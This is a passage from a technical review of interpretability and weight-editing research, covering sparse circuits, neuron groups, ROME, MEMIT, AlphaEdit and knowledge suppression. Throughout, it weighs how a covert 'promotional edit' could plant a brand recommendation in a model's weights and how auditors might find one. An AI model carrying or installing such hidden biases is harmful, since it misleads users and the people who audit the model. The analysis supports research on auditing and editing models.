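In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI traced complete computations through individual weights. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform the task. These circuits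 were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses only nine weights. In the first layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes. Reversing the sign of the one weight that carries the second signal into the attention head should therefore make the model close double quotes with single ones and vice versa.

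Even in this circuit, editing a whole neuron could have side effects. The task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's components and the rest of the model, so the edit could also affect whatever the others do.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In a long list, the average should become too small and the model should close too few brackets, and the full model did make this mistake. Anyone editing a model's weights needs to make the same kind of prediction, from weights to behaviour, first.

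These results are hard to apply to the models that people use. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser reduced its capability, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with components that translate between the two, but they describe those results as preliminary.

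### Interference weights

In a dense model, a connection between two concepts is usually not stored as one number. A model can represent more concepts than its residual stream has coordinates by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The strength of the connection between two concepts is then a sum over many stored weights, which also contribute to other connections. Some of the resulting connections don't help the model's predictions and may make them worse, but the model can't remove them without disturbing connections it needs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

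Olah and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial network that had to pass 100 features through 20 coordinates. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, the useful connections were similar in both versions, but the interference weights were unrelated. Comparing two versions is therefore one way to tell useful connections from interference, but someone editing a published model rarely has a second version trained from scratch. In a more realistic variant, useful connections and interference overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones didn't reliably separate the two. Olah and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary.

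Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found the same thing in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, a residual stream with 256 coordinates and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers used its 2.9 million stored weights to calculate the strength of about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs.

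The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads instead to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it. Its measured effect on the output is about 1,000 times smaller than that of the most influential connections from "IN".

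Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Ranking connections by their measured effect on the output worked better. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and the connections with the most effect were overwhelmingly helpful. But some harmful connections ranked fairly high, and the helpful connections alone outnumbered the model's original weights.

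The strongest apparent connection between pizza and a brand may therefore have no influence on real answers. Someone making a promotional edit would have to measure the connection's effect on ordinary text, and even then couldn't change it without affecting other connections that share its stored weights.

### How many neurons an answer depends on

Rewriting a neuron's whole output vector can promote a word much more precisely than changing a single weight, but one neuron may not be enough to change an answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so one can often understand how the model recalls it even though no single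 neuron stores it.

They also found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once; this happened in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can add the same output for unrelated subjects. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John". Rewriting its output vector to change the answer about the Gospel might also change the answer about the program. To foresee this, an editor has to look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds.

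Some behaviours depend on only a few neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence on the most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with that activation. They linked neurons that were often influential on the same prompts, then clustered the resulting network into groups. They tested the groups on new prompts, both by removing a group and by keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

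Six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The model's original top choice had an average probability of 57 per cent, and removing the six neurons changed that probability by 42 percentage points on average. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the six and four other neurons influential on many kinds of text, the probability changed by 8 points.

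The table shows what happened on single prompts when they removed this group and four others.

| What the group does | Neurons | Top prediction before | Top prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes words that start with a vowel after "an" | 6 | "essential", 75% | "crucial", 33% |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "are", 100% | "is", 65% |
| Copies a name from earlier in the text | 7 | "Delta", 100% | "location", 85% |
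| Adds numbers | 8 | "three", 88% | "four", 65% |
| Holds back the word "fraction" | 2 | "fractions", 21% | "fractions", 74% |

In the first four cases, removal disrupted a function, and the new answer was whatever the rest of the model made most likely. The last case is closer to a promotional edit, because removing two neurons more than tripled the probability of one word, "fractions". This worked because "fractions" was already the most likely token and the two neurons were suppressing it. Deleting neurons could promote a brand this way only if the model already had a strong tendency to name it.

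Removing any one of the six "an" neurons had almost no effect, because the others were enough to produce the behaviour. This redundancy makes it hard to remove a behaviour by changing a single neuron, but such a change can still add a behaviour. Deleting a neuron removes only its own contribution, but editing one can add a new vector of any size, up to the point where the model stops writing coherently. Experiments that switch neurons off can therefore underestimate the effect of rewriting one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used the output vectors of existing neurons as steering vectors and found that these changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained vectors.

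Small groups of neurons explain only a minority of what the model does. With groups limited to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The remaining predictions may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. Someone editing the model therefore can't assume that a small group of neurons accounts for the link between pizza and a drink.

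### The dispute over readable neurons

Until recently, most researchers thought that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts and were of little use for understanding a model. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a small model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, researchers on an OpenAI project judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, as do most of the researchers who worked with Shilov.

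Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job, and should not be taken as precise.

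The essay's strongest evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, and many attributed this to superposition, in which a lack of space forces a network to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If a lack of space were the cause, these versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

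For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to recursive generalization, the essay's term for a neuron gradually extending from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then responded to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last stages might conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated patterns.

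Tigges and colleagues tested parts of this argument in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their recorded range.

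They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would become active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. An editor would face a harder task, because a description that distinguishes a passage about pizza from a random one may not distinguish it from a passage about burgers. In a harder test, the researchers replaced neurons' strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions. Removing the neurons lowered performance, and the simulated values restored 73 per cent of the most that such a replacement could restore. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several distinct functions. One mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second function for tornadoes.

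If Cammarata is right, an editor could search for a suitable neuron by its description and estimate the side effects of changing it. In Qwen3-32B, for example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Editing its output vector would therefore affect answers about the Titanic more than answers about those related subjects. The same descriptions could help an auditor find the edit.

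Several researchers were sceptical of the essay, according to replies reported by MIT Technology Review and summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thought it stretched the meaning of "readable" too far.

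About three weeks after these replies appeared, Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which partly counter the charge that the argument was only a hunch. The measurements don't resolve Hilton's objection, because describing most neurons one at a time doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

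If the sceptics are right, targeted edits could still succeed. An editor can check directly whether the model names the brand on the pizza prompt, and Meng and colleagues' rank-one method doesn't require a description of what the neurons mean. But it would be much harder to predict what else an edit will change, because the descriptions would leave out weak activations and interactions between neurons.

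*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether the result of Tigges and colleagues holds for other models. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, had to keep active on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more active neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold as the models grew, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

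| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers suggest that an edit to one neuron has to outweigh more contributions in a larger model, so it might need to be stronger or involve more neurons. They don't show how many neurons matter for a particular answer, because the test requires the model to preserve its predictions on all kinds of text at once. That takes far more neurons than a single choice, such as the word after "an".

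The study also qualifies the 7.8 per cent figure from Tigges and colleagues, who had left untouched one expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12 per cent. These results do not test Cammarata's claim that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plan to examine separately.

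In two other mixture-of-experts models, part of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Changing a neuron in one expert also has no direct effect on tokens that the router sends to other experts. This could make a promotional edit more specific, but the edit would fail on any rewording of the pizza question that the router sent to other experts.

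## Experiments that rewrite a stored fact

Much of the evidence on weight edits comes from experiments that replace a true fact with a false one. In a common example, an unedited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", and the edit should make it write "Rome". A fact like this is easy to test because it has one known answer, it can be worded in several ways, and the model should still give the correct location for related landmarks such as the Louvre.

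### Tracing a fact and editing it

Before changing facts, Meng and colleagues tried to find which parts of a model recall them. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same sentence three times. The first run is normal and records every activation. The second run adds random noise to the starting lists of numbers for the tokens in "The Eiffel Tower", which hides the subject and makes "Paris" unlikely. The third run adds the same noise but restores the recorded activations at one token and layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, those activations carried information that the answer depends on.

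In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered the probability GPT-J gave to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 92.3 to 0.1 per cent. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, Meng and colleagues measured an average fall of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The MLP and attention tests restored several neighbouring layers at once, so the trace points to a region of the model rather than one layer.

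They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the last token of the subject, here "Tower". The stream at "Tower" can't contain information from later words, so the MLPs have to add many facts about the tower at once. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant one to the end of the sentence.

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), applies the rank-one formula to one MLP output matrix in the region that tracing identified. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at layer 18. The key is computed at the token "Tower" and averaged over 50 short random openings. ROME then searches for an output vector that makes "Rome" likely after the prompt while keeping the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the edited model still describes a tower.

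To test the method, the researchers compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. The tests for efficacy, generalisation and specificity only compare the probabilities of these two answers. The false answer should be more probable than the true one on the target prompt and its rewordings, and less probable on prompts about neighbouring subjects. These tests are lenient, because the false answer "Rome" would pass on the target prompt with a probability of 2 per cent if "Paris" had 1 per cent.

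ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Its formula for one layer is

$$\Delta = R K^{\mathsf T}\,(C + K K^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys of all the new facts, $R$ holds the differences between the desired and current outputs, and $C$ again describes ordinary text. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force the layer to give exactly the desired output, but only minimises the total error over old and new facts together. It also divides the work between layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The first of these six supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on.

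The table gives the CounterFact scores, in per cent. The specificity of the unedited model is in brackets.

| Method and model | Facts edited | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000, in succession | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
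| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 10,000 at once | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 (81.6) |

ROME worked well for up to about ten successive edits and had begun to fail by 32. After 10,000, its scores were no better than chance. MEMIT avoided this, but it is not a small edit by number of weights, since the six matrices it changes in GPT-J hold about 400 million, nearly 7 per cent of the model.

### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

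Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit works best at the layer where a fact seems to be stored, and found that the location barely predicted success. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each fact at one layer at a time and compared the success of the edit with the strength of the trace there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

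This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so there was little variation for a trace to explain. But the result doesn't depend on ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including ones that weaken or strengthen a fact the model already has. The trace never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

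Many facts also appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT change, for instance in layers 16 to 20, yet edits to the usual layers still changed them. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, and that a strong enough edit to one layer can override what the others add to the residual stream.

A successful edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't show that layer 6 held the original fact. The later result fits Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle layer could hold a given fact, but it casts doubt on their use of tracing to pick the layer. The only part of the original finding that remains is that the last token of the subject matters, since edits aimed at that token worked better than edits aimed at others.

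Some later researchers chose layers by trial instead. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) used layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, whereas the original MEMIT used 3 to 8. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a six-layer model on artificial facts and found that tracing could be useful for one editing method and misleading for another. Tracing correctly pointed to the first layer as the best place for a ROME edit. With fine-tuning, however, changing the last layers did the least harm to the model's other knowledge, and tracing gave little indication of this.

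### Scores when the edited model writes freely

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models could produce a whole answer unaided, which the usual tests don't require. They took questions that a model got wrong, edited in the correct answer, let the model reply in its own words and had another language model judge the reply. In Llama 2 7B Chat, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests.

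The average somewhat understates how well weight edits did, because two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, store new facts in added components and leave the original weights alone. These two scored only 1.2 and 21.6 per cent, while ROME scored 58.5 and MEMIT 55.2. The best result on these questions was 69.1 per cent, for ROME in Llama 3 8B, still far below the 98.7 per cent that the same edits scored on the usual test.

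Yang and colleagues traced most of the difference to two features of the older tests. The first is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of an answer before checking each next token, so a model that would have started with the wrong word can still earn credit for the rest. The second is that the older tests cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the researchers let Llama 3 8B continue until it stopped naturally, ROME's success on plain questions fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize and then repeated the name many times. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, but then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

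Both features would also make an advertisement look more successful than it is. If a brand name takes three tokens and the test supplies the first two, a high score doesn't show that the model would ever start writing the name on its own. The test also wouldn't reveal if the model repeats the name for the rest of its reply.

### Damage from successive edits

Keeping a model up to date by editing means adding new edits to a model that already contains old ones. MEMIT works much worse for this than for a single large batch of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edits were applied to GPT-J in succession, performance declined slowly at first and then collapsed after about 1,400 edits.

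In the free-writing tests by Yang and colleagues, 1,000 edits made most methods useless. The average success rate across three models was about 9 per cent, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2 per cent or less. A form of fine-tuning did best, with 23 to 53 per cent depending on the model, but the fine-tuned models scored at most 20 per cent on unrelated questions. When the researchers made 100 MEMIT edits in five batches, the first batch worked well until later batches disrupted it.

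AlphaEdit, a method published in 2025, aims to prevent this damage. It starts with a sample of keys $K_0$ for the knowledge that the model should keep, and finds the input patterns that none of these keys use, called their null space. A projection matrix $P$ then removes from each edit everything that would respond to the sampled keys. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer's output for the protected knowledge stays exactly the same. In the earlier example with two neurons, an edit for pizza that protects the burger prompt would use only the part of the pizza pattern perpendicular to the burger pattern. The leakage would fall from 60 per cent to zero.

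Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the experiments with the published code and largely confirmed the original scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, efficacy was 99.3 per cent and generalisation was 93.4 per cent, but specificity fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent. They then made many more edits than the 3,000 in the original study. The table shows efficacy in per cent.

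| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

By 5,000 edits, all four models were doing roughly as well as a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or an evaluation error. General ability also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

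How well the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen 2.5 3B, but efficacy after 2,000 edits was only 45.3 per cent on Gemma 2 2B, and on Phi-3 efficacy hardly changed from its starting value. Gemma 2 has an additional normalisation step after each MLP, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this step rescales the edit in a way that AlphaEdit's calculation does not include.

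More worryingly, the models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though the scores still looked excellent. A score for how well the text fits the new fact was 3.4 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 32.4 in the original study. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, so they couldn't determine whether the software or the edits caused the incoherence.

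AlphaEdit's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the equation. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much successive edits disturbed existing knowledge in Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, the disturbance grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than with MEMIT. The equation requires patterns that the protected keys don't use at all, but AlphaEdit also accepts patterns they use slightly, as long as the measured use doesn't exceed a threshold, as *FisherEdit* (2026) explains. Each edit can therefore disturb existing knowledge a little, and these disturbances add up. AlphaEdit also relies on a limited sample of keys. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, says the available space may run out as the number of edits grows.

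Several newer methods are designed to make this protection last. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists BetaEdit; EvoEdit, which updates the null space as editing proceeds; and LOKI, which is meant for editing over a model's whole lifetime. These methods all address the damage from successive edits. AlphaEdit was a real advance on that problem. It remained stable for 3,000 edits, while MEMIT collapsed after about 1,400, although the two figures come from different experiments. There is less reason to think AlphaEdit solved the problems with free writing. Yang and colleagues did not test it, and the incoherent text in the reproduction suggests these problems may remain.

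### Old answers that return

An edited model can also revert to its original answer when the prompt changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to name Donald Trump as the US president instead of Joe Biden. The model gave the new answer to "The President of the United States is", but went back to Biden when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words.

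The researchers placed three kinds of text before the prompt and recorded how often the old answer returned, in per cent.

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 55 | 53 | 73 |
| The old answer, repeated | 62 | 40 | 68 |
| A question that names the old answer | 38 | 37 | 35 |

All three methods had 100 per cent efficacy on the same facts. AlphaEdit did worst with two of the three kinds of text, so protecting other knowledge does not make the new fact more robust. Xie and colleagues built their test sets from cases that had shown the effect, so the percentages are not failure rates for edits in general. All three kinds of text also mention the old answer, so a model may simply copy a name it has just read.

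Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some attention heads in the later layers, which the edits hadn't touched, still supplied the old fact by adding it to the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Switching off the most active of these heads in the model edited with ROME lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57 to 36 per cent and raised that of the new one from 16 to 21 per cent. The old answer also became more likely because the extra text weakened the new one in the earlier layers, at the last token of the subject.

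This fits the explanation Hase and colleagues proposed. If an edit overrides a fact without removing it, the right prompt can bring back the old answer. A tester could use such prompts to look for suspected edits, but would need some idea of the original answer to write them.

### Changing an answer and changing what a model treats as true

If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, other facts would change too, such as the country it is in and the list of sights in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and finds that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worst on questions that need two steps, such as naming the language people speak in the city where the tower stands,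 and that performance falls further with each added step. *ChainEdit* (2025) considers the hardest category to be logical generalisation, in which a model has to combine the new fact with a general rule.

An edit can fail when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An independent researcher found a similar limit after editing GPT-2 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model wrote fluently about the tower's place in Rome when the prompt named it, but when asked about famous sights in Rome without naming the tower, it still wrote about the Colosseum. A prompt about Paris could still lead the model to place the tower there. The key comes from the tokens "Eiffel Tower", so a prompt without them may never activate the edit.

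With ordinary models, it is hard to list everything that should follow from a fact, so Iofinova and Alistarh invented all the facts. Their model has 31 million weights, and in the basic version they trained it on six facts about each of 120,000 invented subjects. They compared ROME with full fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in any way, and with low-rank fine-tuning, which limits each change to a small number of independent directions (32 to 128 in this study).

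All three methods worked well for changing a single fact, although ROME failed about 5 per cent of the time. Ten different changes needed a rank of at least 64, and higher ranks did more damage to the model's other knowledge.

In a second version of the data, the first fact about each subject fully determined the second. ROME changed the first fact every time, but the second changed to match in only 90 per cent of cases. The researchers also tried to give every subject the same value for the first fact. Full fine-tuning did this but left the second fact almost entirely unchanged, so the original information was still in the model. Low-rank changes carried over to the second fact more often, so full fine-tuning had the more superficial effect even though it can change the weights more freely.

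The third version included chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing the employer had almost no effect on the model's answer for where Mary lived, whichever editing method the researchers used. The main cause may be how the model learned these facts rather than the editing methods. It could learn a third fewer subjects when the data contained these chains, which suggests that it had memorised each person's town separately instead of deriving it from the employer. If so, changing the employer would not change the town. Larger models do make some such connections, as in the earlier example of a city, its state and the state's capital, so the result for this very small model may understate how far edits can spread.

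A model that treated the tower's move as true would answer reversed questions consistently, draw the obvious conclusions and keep giving the new location when a prompt mentioned Paris. Current weight edits don't reliably produce any of these behaviors, but they are good at changing what a model is likely to write directly after a familiar subject. This may be because the edits change a step in recall, while a statement in the prompt is available to every later step of the computation.

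This is a serious shortcoming in an edit meant to correct a fact. It matters less for a recommendation, because very little follows logically from the claim that a certain drink goes well with pizza, so a promotional edit could succeed by changing the answer alone. But it could also fail in the same way as an edited fact, if a customer mentioned a rival drink and the model returned to its original recommendation.

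## Experiments that suppress content

Stopping a model from mentioning something is an easier goal for an edit than installing a new answer, because almost any other sensible answer will do. But success is also easier to overestimate, because many tests don't distinguish suppression from erasure. An edit suppresses content if the content stops appearing in the output, and erases it only if nobody can recover the information from the model.

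### Three places to intervene

Suppose a neuron detects text about soft drinks and adds a vector that makes "cola" more likely. An editor can change the neuron's input weights so that it no longer responds to such text, or change its output vector so that it still responds but no longer promotes the word. The editor can also remove the direction for "cola" from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, as described earlier, which stops every neuron and attention head from writing along that direction.

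A gated neuron has two input vectors, and the effect of an edit depends on which one is changed. If the stream's dot product is 3 with the gate vector and 2 with the other vector, the activation is about 5.7. Reversing the gate vector changes the activation to −0.3, which nearly switches the neuron off for this text. Reversing the other vector changes it to −5.7, so the neuron pushes "cola" down as strongly as it used to push it up.

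### One neuron and Sherlock Holmes

*Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal* (Davies, Iacovides and Mandic, 2024) describes edits to input weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model a long description of a concept, such as the detective Sherlock Holmes, ending with "This is a description of", and recorded its internal state vector at the last token. They then made about 11 million noisy copies of this vector and averaged the ones that gave "Sherlock" a probability of at least 95 per cent. The model's MLPs have 917,504 input vectors, two for each neuron. The researchers replaced those most similar to the averaged vector with rescaled copies of it pointing the opposite way.

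Replacing a single vector of 4,096 weights lowered the probability of "Sherlock" after a description of the detective from 0.41 to 0.00. Suppressing "Saturn" took four replaced vectors (0.77 to 0.00), and suppressing "Voldemort", the Harry Potter villain, took three (0.19 to 0.00).

The researchers also tested for other routes to the same knowledge. Given the opening "Sherlock Holmes is", the edited model called Holmes "a high quality game" and, in another attempt, named the wrong author. In a second test, the researchers replaced one vector for "dog", which they had found with an English description. The French and German words for "dog" also fell to 0.00 when the model was given descriptions in those languages, and it suggested wolves, lynxes and lions instead.

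In a follow-up, *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) says TARS showed that editing one neuron's weights can be enough to remove knowledge of a concept. In the first of these tests, the prompt supplied the name and the model still described Holmes wrongly, so the edit did more than block a word. But the evidence supports a weaker claim, because a wrong description doesn't show that the information is gone. According to Davies, the edited weights were in the up-projection, the input vector that doesn't act as the gate. The neuron may therefore have worked in reverse whenever Holmes came up, which could confuse later layers without removing anything they store. Davies and colleagues did not test whether the model could pick Holmes from a list, or whether a little retraining would bring the right answers back.

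In the first part of their study, by contrast, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the answer for 15 of 18 facts, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026). For single next-word predictions in the GPT-2-sized model, Oskin found 13 components (MLP neurons and parts of attention heads) without which a prediction failed. These counts come from different models and tests. TARS may also have made one neuron counteract the others instead of just switching it off.

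Davies and colleagues measured side effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two versions of a model give every possible next token the same probability. After they removed five concepts from one model, the median divergence was between 0.09 and 0.89 on the articles about those concepts, but only 0.0015 on general Wikipedia text. However, a small median does not rule out a few large changes, and the researchers reported no test on closely related subjects, such as other fictional detectives, although they had named such a test as a way to check specificity.

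Suppressing a less famous name could well affect related subjects too. Davies found a dominant neuron for Sherlock Holmes in Llama 3.1 8B, but a search for a "Dumbledore" neuron found a more general "wizard" neuron. Forcing that neuron to stay active made the model talk about wizards, not Dumbledore. Someone trying to suppress a minor drinks brand might find only a neuron for soft drinks, and suppress all the brand's rivals too.

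### Private facts and memorised passages

Other researchers have edited neurons' output weights. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) taught two Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to remove them. An existing approach finds the neurons that matter for a fact and sets their whole output vectors to zero. The researchers' method, FeatureErase, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a larger set of features, each ideally with one meaning. FeatureErase finds the features that are active for the fact, estimates which weights in the MLP output matrices they depend on most, and sets only those weights to zero.

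The table shows the results for the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, in per cent.

| After the edit, the model | FeatureErase | Zeroing whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact when asked directly | 81 | 62 |
| Fails to give it when the question is reworded | 77 | 25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | 60 | 19 |

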